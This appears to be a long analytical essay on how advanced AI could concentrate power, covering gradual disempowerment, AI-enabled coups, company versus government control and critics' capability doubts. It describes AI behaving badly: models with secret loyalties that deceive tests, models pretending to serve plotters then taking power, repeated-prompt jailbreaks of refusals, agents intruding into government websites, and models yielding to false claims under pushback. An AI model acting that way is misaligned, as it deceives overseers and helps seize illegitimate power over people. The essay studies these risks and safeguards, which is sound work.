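Both AI Now and Kulveit and colleagues locate the danger in institutions and incentives, and neither argument depends on an AI that seeks power. In both accounts, companies turn money into political influence, officials adopt AI because it gives them more control, and the people affected have trouble finding out what is happening. AI Now could accept most of Kulveit and colleagues' description of lobbying without changing its view of AGI.

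These accounts differ on how much human work AI has to replace. Michigan's fraud software harmed people while the state still depended on its residents for nearly everything. Gradual disempowerment requires AI to do most of the work that companies and governments now depend on. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) goes further and connects the breakdown of democratic institutions to human-level AGI. It calls this breakdown a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome that would be very harmful. AI Now's account already includes both handing tasks to software and the political influence of companies, so gradual disempowerment mostly requires those processes to cross a threshold and involves few new ones.

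The other difference is whether people could recover what they had lost. AI Now thinks courts, unions and voters can still break the companies' power, while Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI does not by itself make the loss permanent, because people may keep the right to overrule it, the ability to replace it and institutions that can change the arrangement. A case for permanence must show that people have lost all such means of regaining control. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think that correction would become harder, but not that it would become impossible.

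Oil-producing countries offer some evidence that people can regain political influence. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 had become more democratic, with the largest gains among the bigger producers. One likely reason is that their rulers had to rely on their people again. But Drago and Laine point out that AI, unlike oil, would not run out. If it kept getting cheaper and better, rulers might never need the public's work again, and people could regain influence only through whatever votes, courts and property rights still bound those rulers.

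## AI-enabled coups: what they need and what today's mechanisms supply

Votes, courts and property rights could protect people after automation only if nobody took them away by force. Every coup so far has needed some people to carry it out and many more to stand aside.

### Coups without AI

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other elites within the state to remove the chief executive. The attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Many researchers now use this definition. The paper counts 457 attempts, of which almost exactly half succeeded. Africa had 169, the Americas 145 and Europe 12. Powell and Thyne still update the list, and in August 2026 they added an attempt in Niger.

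This definition leaves out two kinds of takeover that matter for AI. A president who illegally extends his own power is already the chief executive, so Powell and Thyne removed 52 such "self-coups" from their list of candidates. The head of an AI company would not count either, because he is outside the state. The historical record is therefore little help in estimating how likely either kind is.

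Small forces have often been enough to carry out a coup. Davidson and colleagues cite the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains why in *Seizing power*, which draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. Soldiers don't want to fight their own army, so they try to guess which side will win and then join it. Plotters seize the radio station to announce that the whole military already supports them, because "if you can convince people that's the case, it becomes the case", as Singh put it in an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019).

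In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), the historian Danny Orbach accepts much of this but thinks Singh neglects ideology and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Tokyo in 1936, junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers in a revolt that some generals seemed ready to support, until the emperor ordered the army to put it down. Soldiers considered the emperor divine, so no rebel could expect the others to keep resisting him. In Turkey in 2016, plotters captured a major television station and announced their victory, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

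Orbach's criticism helps to explain why coups are rare in mature democracies. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that American military personnel are loyal to the Constitution and strongly expect their colleagues to be loyal too. A general who announced that the army had joined him would not be believed. Europe's low coup count is weaker evidence for this pattern than it looks, because much of the continent was not democratic. Svolik (2012) notes in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships* that Eastern Europe's communist governments also kept firm control of their armies.

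Leaders can attempt coups even in mature democracies. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea. The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports that a court sentenced five former commanders to between nine and 18 years in prison. The court found that they had sent troops to the National Assembly and the election commission and organized teams to arrest politicians. Martial law lasted only hours, even though senior officers had obeyed Yoon. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that lawmakers broke through a blockade of heavily armed soldiers and police and voted to repeal martial law.

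Rulers who have already escaped elections need armed supporters too. Svolik (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, explains that police cannot suppress an uprising of tens of thousands of people, so a dictator's last resort is the army. But an army strong enough to save him could also remove him, and it can demand money and privileges in return for its help. Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali avoided this danger by keeping his army small and out of politics. When protests overwhelmed his police in 2011, the army's chief of staff defied his orders to help the police, and Ben Ali fled. Svolik quotes David Hume, who wrote in 1741 that a tyrant could drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". A ruler with obedient machines would not have to depend on an army that could remove him or refuse his orders.

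### Why the number of people matters

Suppose a coup needs *n* people, any one of whom could stop it by refusing. If each independently has a 1 percent chance of refusing, the chance that they all comply is 0.99 to the power *n*.

| People needed | Chance that all comply |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

Real soldiers do not decide independently. If Singh is right, a thousand of them might all comply because each expected the others to, or one visible refusal might set off hundreds more. Most coups can also survive the loss of a few participants. The table is a poor forecast for a real army, but it shows how much safer a plotter would be with ten indispensable helpers than with a thousand.

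Copies of one AI model would be much less independent than soldiers because they share the same training and so would tend to respond to the same order in the same way. If the model had a 1 percent chance of refusing, and every copy made the same choice, there would be a 99 percent chance that a thousand copies would all comply. But if the model reliably refused to take part in coups, looking for more willing copies would not help the plotter.

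A plotter with private access to a military AI system could also test in advance how it responds to unlawful orders. Davidson and colleagues note that knowing this would make a coup attempt much less risky. Asking a colonel to join a coup, by contrast, is dangerous because the colonel may report it.

The plotter wouldn't need to control all of a military's AI systems either. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggests that 10 percent could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Designers might well choose inaction as the cautious default, but in Singh's account, coups succeed because most of the army stays in its barracks.

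### Three ways AI could replace supporters

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. They estimate that one company could run between a million and 10 billion human-equivalent copies by 2030. They expect the largest company to have enough computing power for 10²³ calculations per second, and they divide this by estimates of what a human brain does, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Restrepo's higher estimates for the brain would give 100,000 to 10 million copies. These estimates all depend on AI using computing power as efficiently as a brain does, and nobody knows whether it will.

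An AI system has singular loyalty when it is openly built to obey one person or small group instead of the law or an institution. For this to enable a military coup, AI would have to control robots and drones well enough to replace soldiers, and the armed forces would have to use such machines widely, though not everywhere. Officials would be easier to replace, because much of their work isn't physical. A president could then have AI carry out orders that a civil servant might have delayed, leaked or refused.

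This could happen without anyone planning a coup. Davidson and colleagues imagine a military that buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. Nobody would notice the omission until the head of state gave an illegal order. Specifying the priority in advance is also difficult, because courts, legislatures and presidents may disagree about what the law is, and a robot in the field may have too little information to determine whether an order is legal.

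An AI system has a secret loyalty if it covertly serves someone other than its apparent user or owner. An army could buy a system that passed every test and still served an executive at the company that made it. The system would have to understand that person's interests, pursue them in unfamiliar situations and hide that it was doing so. In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues judged that researchers could already train models to deceive, but only in basic ways that were easy to discover. They also thought it would be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent model without colleagues noticing. They expect building one unnoticed to become easier once AI does most AI development, since fewer people would be watching. Detection may also improve, so the danger depends on whether inspectors have tools as good as the developer's.

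Exclusive access, where only a few insiders can use the most capable AI, is the only one of the three risk factors that doesn't require governments or armies to deploy anything. A president with far better strategic advice than the opposition could win elections by large margins, find loopholes in the constitution and prosecute rivals selectively. A small group might also design and build its own weapons in secret, although it would need automated factories as well as very capable software. Attackers could hack military systems from a company's data center, but they could seize a robot army only if one already existed.

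The three factors reinforce one another. A chief executive whose AI researchers obeyed only him could order them to make later models secretly loyal to him. A president with exclusive access to the best AI could ask it whether the army's machines were loyal enough to support a coup. A secretly loyal model could do its best work only for the person it served, which would give that person exclusive access to its full abilities even if thousands of people used it.

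In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, which needs no robot soldiers, officers come to rely on a single AI adviser because it is better than its competitors. Plotters hack it and have it tell every officer at once that the coup already has broad support. In Singh's terms, the adviser does the job of the captured radio station, and it could do that job better because each officer would get a private answer from a source he trusted. But officers in Turkey's army could compare the broadcast with what they saw on their phones, and officers with an AI adviser could do the same. The scenario is most plausible if the attackers also controlled other channels or acted very quickly. Because it depends on heavy reliance on one supplier, it is closer to the AI Now Institute's account than any scenario involving robots is.

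### How far militaries have gone

Armed forces have adopted AI more readily for finding targets and informing commanders than for replacing soldiers. The US military uses Maven, a Palantir system that combines satellite images and other data to identify possible targets, and NATO bought a version in 2025. Such tools reduce the number of analysts a commander needs, but people still decide what to do with the results, and others still have to drive the vehicles and fire most of the weapons.

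Machines have replaced soldiers on the battlefield more in Ukraine than in any other war. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones. But people operated those machines remotely, and an operator can refuse an order just as a soldier can. Some drones can now follow a target on their own in the final seconds of flight, after jamming has cut off the operator, but a person still decides whether to launch the attack. As of late 2026, no country has announced a force that could seize and hold a capital without human soldiers.

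The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a 2012 Defense Department directive, revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. It does not ban them. The laws of war also apply, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. These rules aim mainly to prevent accidents and unlawful killing, and they do not specify whom a machine should obey if a president and a court disagree.

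Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that militaries design their AI systems only to follow instructions and hold human operators responsible for obeying the law. This is sensible while there are human operators, but if robots replaced them too, the same design would produce soldiers that never refuse an order. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggests that programming such robots simply to follow the commander in chief might be completely legal under current American law.

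### Would the AI obey?

A coup carried out by machines would require them to obey reliably, or at least the plotters to believe they would. Describing AI simply as a tool of its owners assumes reliable obedience. Brennan and colleagues' account mostly makes this assumption, which is reasonable for the software they describe. Michigan's fraud detector, for example, had no way to object to its task. The state could also tolerate the detector's errors, but a plotter would suffer from his machines' errors, perhaps within minutes.

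Developers do not want their models to be purely obedient. Davidson and colleagues complained in April 2025 that existing rules for AI behavior were not designed with coups in mind. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new version of its constitution, the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. One of its few absolute prohibitions is on helping anyone seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, the military or the economy. The constitution compares Claude to the "many hands" that such seizures have always needed, and tells Claude to refuse even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, more generally rules out uses that undermine human autonomy or participation in civic life.

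Anthropic's rule follows the same reasoning as Svolik and the table of refusals, and is meant to build into the model the check that automation would remove. But the constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company has others for specialized uses. Davidson and colleagues also quote OpenAI's statement that it trains some research models not to refuse requests, even unsafe ones. A company can also rewrite its own rules, so a prohibition that applies to Anthropic's executives depends on staff and procedures to stop those executives from training a different model.

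Even a model trained to follow the rule may fail to apply it. Davidson and colleagues wrote that it was still fundamentally difficult to make models resist determined attempts to get around their training. If a model refuses a request for help 99 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, a user who tries 100 different versions has a 63 percent chance of getting help at least once. Each extra attempt makes success more likely, whereas each extra person made it less likely in the calculation about soldiers. Monitoring can catch a user who tries this often, unless that user controls the monitoring.

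Many steps toward a coup look innocent on their own. Lobbying is legal, and searching a computer network for weaknesses is the same work whether someone means to fix them or exploit them. A model that sees only one conversation may be unable to tell which is intended. It is also easier to mislead than a person who can call colleagues and check the news, because whoever runs it can control what it knows about recent events. For example, a president could falsely tell a military AI system that rebels had taken over the legislature.

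Hidden loyalties are a separate problem, because a model could follow every rule in tests and still break them later. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams with access to the model's training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. This suggests that outside inspectors could detect hidden loyalties if companies let them see the training data. But the teams knew they were looking for something, and the model had not been built by a more advanced AI trying to deceive them.

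AI models that don't reliably obey would not necessarily prevent a coup. Davidson and colleagues point out that plotters might trust a model that only pretended to serve them, succeed at first, and then lose power to it. Obviously unreliable models would deter plotters more, but they would also be a poor choice for running an army.

### What the critics describe and what is missing

The mechanisms AI Now describes supply many of the conditions that would help a coup plotter, but almost none of the means for AI to replace the people who now stop coups.

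| Condition for a coup | What exists today | What is still missing | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few developers | A handful of companies build the best models | A lead so large that no outsider can check the leader's systems | Share access with auditors and others; avoid a single national project |
| A route into the state | Contracts with military and immigration agencies | AI in posts that control the use of force | Buy from several independent suppliers; write limits into contracts |
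| Weak oversight | Agencies that skip required assessments; courts that act late | Loss of the officials and judges who can still intervene | Technical experts in the legislature; independent audits |
| Secrecy | Little public information about models used inside companies | A few insiders who control the best models without colleagues | Disclosure, records of use, protection for whistleblowers |
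| No one to refuse | Software that reduces the need for some staff | Machines that can replace soldiers and officials | Prevent any one person from commanding enough machines for a coup |
| Loyalty to the plotter | Software that follows its owner's instructions | Reliable obedience to illegal orders, open or hidden | Train models to refuse; audit them for secret loyalties |

Market control matters here mainly because it determines who could inspect a dominant developer. If several companies have models of similar quality, one company can examine another's work, and an army can use the models to monitor each other. Buying from several suppliers would be less useful if they all designed their products with the same company's AI, since the products might then share its flaws or hidden loyalties. Davidson and colleagues therefore want the underlying AI to come from several developers too. Breaking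 up large companies, as AI Now prefers, would help with this, but antitrust rulings don't determine whose orders a robot follows.

Secrecy has become more important as companies use their best models internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns that a company could accumulate power undetected if it never released its most advanced systems to the public. It says that governance of internal use appeared to be absent. But it also examines more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union and finds that, in most of them, the word "deploy" could be read to include internal use, so regulators might be able to act under some existing laws. The paper proposes that companies limit who can use each internal system, set up a board to oversee these decisions and tell selected government agencies what the systems can do.

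Such measures would have to bind the most senior people. Ordinary computer security protects a company from outsiders and junior staff, but a chief executive can often demand an exception. Davidson and colleagues recommend that separate teams control different stages of a model's development, that more than one person review the code, and that nobody be able to use an unrestricted model without leaving a record. These steps slow the work down, so a company in a close race has a reason to avoid them.

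The fifth row shows the most important difference between AI Now's account and a coup. Davidson and colleagues propose that orders to military AI pass through several officials, or that several officials approve any large operation, possibly with a judge able to veto it. This would restore only part of the protection that large numbers of soldiers provide, because five officials are easier to choose, bribe or threaten than 5,000 soldiers. It could also delay the response to a real attack, so generals will object to it.

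Automating soldiers would be a threshold within AI Now's account, but the account doesn't cover whom those soldiers would obey. If two armies bought equally capable robots, a president could use one army for a coup but not the other because of how someone had chosen to set the robots' loyalties. Michigan's software, ICE's databases and Amazon's quotas don't show how a government would make that choice, but they do suggest that officials often buy systems before asking about safeguards.

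A determined leader could remove many of these protections. Davidson and colleagues reply that some would be hard for one person to remove, such as contract terms that a supplier enforces, and that others would have defenders in the legislature or the military. They also think that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity appeared. This is plausible for a president who drifts toward illegality but less so for one who has planned a coup for years. To stop a leader with such a plan, a government would have to limit who can command the machines while it still depends on human soldiers, since a leader with a loyal robot army could ignore any limit imposed later.

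## Companies or heads of government: who would hold the power

An army of obedient machines could serve the head of the government that bought it or the head of the company that trained it. The critics worry mostly about companies. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the public's consent while claiming to respect democracy. Davidson and colleagues worry about both company executives and government officials.

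### Forethought's estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post from Forethought's newsletter, estimates how likely the different routes are. It gives a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) arrives this century and that developers solve alignment. The estimate therefore excludes takeovers by AI itself. If there were a 40 percent chance that both assumptions hold, the overall risk from this scenario would be about 9 percent.

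Most of the 23 percent involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its ruler would already command the police and the army and could not be voted out. In the other, the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company, which can supply the technology while the government supplies legal authority and armed force. Routes that involve only a company leader total about 8 percent. nonplus ranks them lower mainly because the company's own government can notice its growing power and stop it.

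The 8 percent figure understates the role of company leaders, because one of them also takes part in the alliance with a democratic leader. All of these figures rest largely on one person's judgment. According to nonplus, the ranges are wide and mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates.

The low figure for companies is especially sensitive to how often governments would notice a takeover attempt in time and still be able to stop it. As an invented example, suppose there is a 40 percent chance that some company leader becomes able to attempt a takeover and decides to try. If the government stops four out of five such attempts, the risk of a successful takeover is 8 percent. If it stops only half, the risk is 20 percent, which is more than the 15 points that the estimate leaves for everyone else.

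### Could a company overpower its government?

Cotra argues that a government might lose its means of stopping a company. Governments will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already use AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can exploit them. Auditors may need it to detect fraud by machines, and armies may need it to defend against other armies' drones.

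This dependence would be less dangerous if several companies sold equally good systems. But if AI research sped up enough for one company to pull far ahead, the police and the army might have to rely on that company alone, even for protection against its own AI. Cotra writes that if the company had trained its AI to obey its chief executive, the government would in effect be run by foreign double agents. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

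Linch, a commenter on Cotra's post, considers partial or full nationalization much more likely. The president's administration would then control which models companies released and whose wishes those models served. Linch finds this worrying too, because it also risks concentrating power.

Whether Cotra or Linch is right depends mostly on timing. A government can send police into a data center today, and no company has an army to stop them. But if the government relies on one supplier for years, its police, communications and weapons might all come to run on the models it wants to seize. Linch's reply therefore holds only if officials recognize the danger while they can still do without the company.

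Recent incidents give some reason to doubt that governments would detect a company's plot to seize power. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the securities regulator in mid-2026. OpenAI did not notice the intrusions, which were found by researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory. In August, OpenAI learned that another agent had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system, but it told the Australian government only on September 10, through a public mailbox. In these cases OpenAI failed to control its agents, and no one was trying to seize power. Still, governments learned late what a company's AI had done inside their own systems, and a company hiding a plot would be harder to catch.

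### Have companies and the state already merged?

Many critics would reject the choice between companies and governments. Brennan and colleagues call the people who run AI companies tech oligarchs, and AI Now's account of the Department of Government Efficiency is partly about corporate and government power merging, since Elon Musk led that effort while running an AI company.

In *The Oligarchy Problem in American Foreign Policy*, Vanderbilt law professor Ganesh Sitaraman (2026) applies the idea to foreign policy. He describes the June 2026 summit of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, where Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sat on either side of President Trump, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic sat next to President Macron of France. Sitaraman argues that concentrated wealth is a national security problem because it corrupts a democracy's foreign relations as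 well as its domestic politics. In a 2019 essay for Democracy Journal, he called the resulting form of government "nationalist oligarchy". Such a government offers populism to the public and special privileges to the rich and well connected, and rigs politics to stay in power.

People who sit beside the president probably have access to him, but the seat is weak evidence of control. The economist Paul Krugman wrote in 2025 that Musk had for a while exerted more power over the US government's operations than any cabinet member or any elected official except Trump. But by then Musk had already fallen out of favor and lost his influence, while Trump was still president. Krugman nonetheless thought that billionaires as a group still largely owned the government.

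In American Prestige's podcast episode *The Oligarch-Authoritarian Bargain* (2026), the economist Christopher Hartwell discusses how wealthy elites who make deals with authoritarians often come to regret them. Russia has the best-known example. A few businessmen helped to finance Boris Yeltsin's re-election in 1996 and acquired valuable state companies cheaply. In 2003, under Yeltsin's successor, Vladimir Putin, the police arrested the richest of them, Mikhail Khodorkovsky. He had money, newspapers to plead his case and friends in parliament, but these did not protect him from Putin, who controlled the police. He spent ten years in prison and lost his oil company.

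The merger argument therefore correctly explains how companies and heads of government come to need each other, but not which side would win a conflict. An AI company might do better than Khodorkovsky did, because the new owner of an oil company can pump oil without the previous owner, while the new owner of an AI company may need the people who built its last model to build the next one.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

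The US government and the AI company Anthropic quarreled in 2026 over how the Defense Department could use Anthropic's Claude model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's contract terms had always barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the department asked for a new term that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

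On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to it. Amodei refused. More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth also told defense contractors not to do any business with the company, even outside military work.

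That last order could have hurt Anthropic far more than losing a contract. Amazon and Google, its main suppliers of computing, both sell to the military, so the order could have cut off its access to that computing. The market concentration that AI Now describes gives a few firms power over their customers, but it also makes the industry easier for a president to pressure, because there are only a few firms to threaten.

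Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On August 27 the California district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The judge noted that the department had kept negotiating with the company after the ban, and that officials were still discussing the use of Anthropic's new Mythos model. But she said the department was free to choose another supplier.

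On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under a different rule (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would redesign Claude to refuse national security work. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work. Constantin (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

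The government has a reasonable case against letting a supplier decide how an army fights. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but objects to its keeping control over lawful military uses of a product the military relies on. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. This argument is stronger against a company that secretly changes its product than against one that states its terms in advance.

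Neither side could force the other to give in. The department did not get Claude without limits, and Anthropic lost its place in the Pentagon. Anthropic survived partly because a court blocked the broadest sanctions and partly because it had many other customers. The department could do without Claude because, as Hegseth told the company, it had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. In Cotra's scenario, it would have no other suppliers. The government's continued interest in Mythos suggests that a company with a much better model would have more bargaining power.

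In this dispute, Anthropic was trying to limit what the state could do, which doesn't fit well with the theory that companies are the main danger. But the California district court found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used its model. A president who ignored the contract could have used Claude to watch Americans without Anthropic knowing.

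### The White House Accord

Seven months after the ban, Amodei dined alone with Trump. Two days later, on September 29, 2026, some 20 technology executives and investors attended a lunch at the White House, where company heads signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Görgen describes the accord as a "morally binding" commitment. It encourages companies to adopt internal controls, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an outside auditor who reports to an independent committee. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta explained that this committee would be each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that breaks its promise.

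Talk of stricter oversight stayed vague. US House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement but did not say what they would be. Görgen adds that Trump suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry, without settling its members or powers.

Görgen concludes that the president has turned the companies' self-regulation into state policy. This supports the merger argument better than the G7 seating plan does, because the companies got terms that required little of them. The accord is poor evidence that they could have resisted stricter terms, since Trump did not try to impose any. In February he had taken only an afternoon to punish a company that defied him. The government may have let the industry choose its own auditors because it cares more about obedience than about safety, rather than because it is weak.

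The accord would also do little to warn the government of a takeover by a company leader. If an auditor found that a chief executive had given a model a secret loyalty, the auditor would report it to a board on which that executive might sit. Cotra wants a third party to verify what companies do, but the value of that check depends on someone outside the company learning the result.

### Money in the 2026 elections

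Companies can also help elect the politicians who regulate them. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor safeguards, so some of the industry's money went to opposing sides. These totals don't show how much the donations changed election results, because donors often support candidates who would have won anyway.

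The elections are weak evidence that anyone can compel anyone else. The companies still spent large sums to influence who held office, which would make little sense if they already controlled the government.

### Who is most likely to seize the state

A theory of corporate power helps predict who will own the most capable AI and who will get favorable rules, but it is much less useful for predicting who would seize the state. In the events of 2026, only the government threatened to take what it wanted by force of law, and it was restrained by a court and a company's refusal. The head of a government already commands armed people who are used to obeying, and can present each new power as lawful. A company leader would have to build that kind of command from nothing, or hide secret control in machines that the state had bought.

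Forethought estimates that the two largest routes to concentrated power are an alliance between a president and an AI company, and an autocracy that overtakes the democracies. The critics' account fits the first route better when it includes the merger of companies and the state. It fits the second less well, because China's Communist Party would not need to capture the state or be captured by a company. AI Now distrusts talk of a race with China because companies use it to escape regulation, but the danger could be real even if companies exploit it.

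Company leaders would be much more likely to hold the power if one developer's AI became so much more capable than its rivals' that the government could neither do without it nor check it. That prospect would also give a president a reason to take over the company first. Nationalization would then remove the danger Cotra describes, but it would give the AI to a president, the kind of person nonplus considers more likely to misuse it. Cotra also proposes training models to obey the law instead of the company and stopping executives from secretly changing that training. This would address both dangers if the same rule applied to presidents.

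## The capabilities the outcomes need and the capabilities the critics deny

A president or company leader could rule through machines only if the machines worked. Critics doubt, for several reasons, that AI will become good enough for this and other extreme outcomes. Some argue that language models do not understand or create anything, and some that AGI is an incoherent goal. Others argue that AI is too unreliable for serious work, or that institutions will adopt it slowly however good it gets. These claims are separate, and each would rule out different outcomes if true.

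### Do language models understand anything?

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller imagine two people stranded on separate islands who message each other through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and starts answering in place of one of the people. It handles small talk well, but when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't give useful advice because it has never come across a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn what it means. A year later, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called such systems "stochastic parrots" because they string words together by probability without grasping their meaning.

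Brennan and colleagues, drawing on Bender and the political scientist Henry Farrell, write that AI "cannot, in fact, create" and can only reflect, compress and remix what people have made. Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that even AGI does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, a ruler would always need human officials.

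Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also objects to claims that AI is general. A system may work on examples it was not trained on, and engineers may be able to train one kind of algorithm for many tasks, but she finds the hope for an algorithm that learns as flexibly as a person far more problematic. In her view, the programs that fold proteins, play chess and translate languages are separate and "all purpose-built", and calling them AI creates the illusion of a single flexible learner.

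The octopus story implies that a system without meaning will fail when it faces something new. Tests can reveal that kind of failure, so the story is about more than whether machines have an inner life.

### Is AGI only a sales pitch?

Gebru and Émile Torres made an engineering argument against AGI in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). Engineers test a product against its intended use, but a system meant to do everything has no defined use, so nobody can test it properly. This is a good reason to think that such a system would be unsafe, but not that it would be weak.

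Gebru has since focused on motives. In an interview in Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she said that "magical machine gods don't exist" and described warnings about them as a coded bid for control, in which billionaires claim that AI will bring utopia if they control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She connected the rhetoric to planned share sales and defense contracts. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, similarly describes technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

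Brennan and colleagues also cite a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative. It promised general advances in AI, mostly by adding computing power and data, and failed by its own standards. They also cite a survey of nearly 500 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 84 percent considered the neural networks behind large models insufficient for it.

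These figures are good evidence that executives who promised AGI within two years did not represent the views of their field in 2025, but weaker evidence about what AI can do. The researchers answered before the advances of 2026. Developers also improve their methods as well as scaling them up, so most respondents could be right about scaling and AGI could still arrive another way. AI Now also argues that nobody agrees on what AGI is. If so, the respondents may have been rejecting quite different things, which weakens AI Now's own evidence.

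### How reliable is reliable enough?

Brennan and colleagues call language models' confident false statements an "intractable problem" and say people then have to check them. They add that attackers can plant misleading material on the web for models to read, or use jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's rules. *Double Agents*, which the AI Now Institute published in July 2026, warns that AI agents meant to defend computer networks magnify the risks to those networks.

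The risk assessment standards that Heidy Khlaaf recommends can be very demanding. Aviation regulators, for example, expect catastrophic system failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and nobody has shown that a language model is close to that reliable.

Models can fail at much simpler tasks. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) describes research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which all 15 models gave up correct answers about the climate after users pushed back. Accuracy fell to 33.8 percent on questions that required policy analysis.

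Small error rates matter most in long tasks. An agent that needs 200 steps to finish a job and has a 1 percent chance of ruining it at each step will succeed only 13 percent of the time. If a test catches 95 percent of the mistakes and lets the agent correct them, the success rate rises to about 90 percent. A model's reliability on a long job can therefore depend heavily on whether something can check its work.

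### Fast progress and slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, and their argument does not depend on AI being weak. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange buildings and production lines. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they mainly reject treating AI as a separate species that will act on the world by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

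In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they still think that people and organizations will set the pace of change. For example, if AI found a promising drug in a day, clinical trials would still take years. They also criticize people who stop at this point without asking how to make the trials faster. They do not treat every delay as a protection, and would like to remove some.

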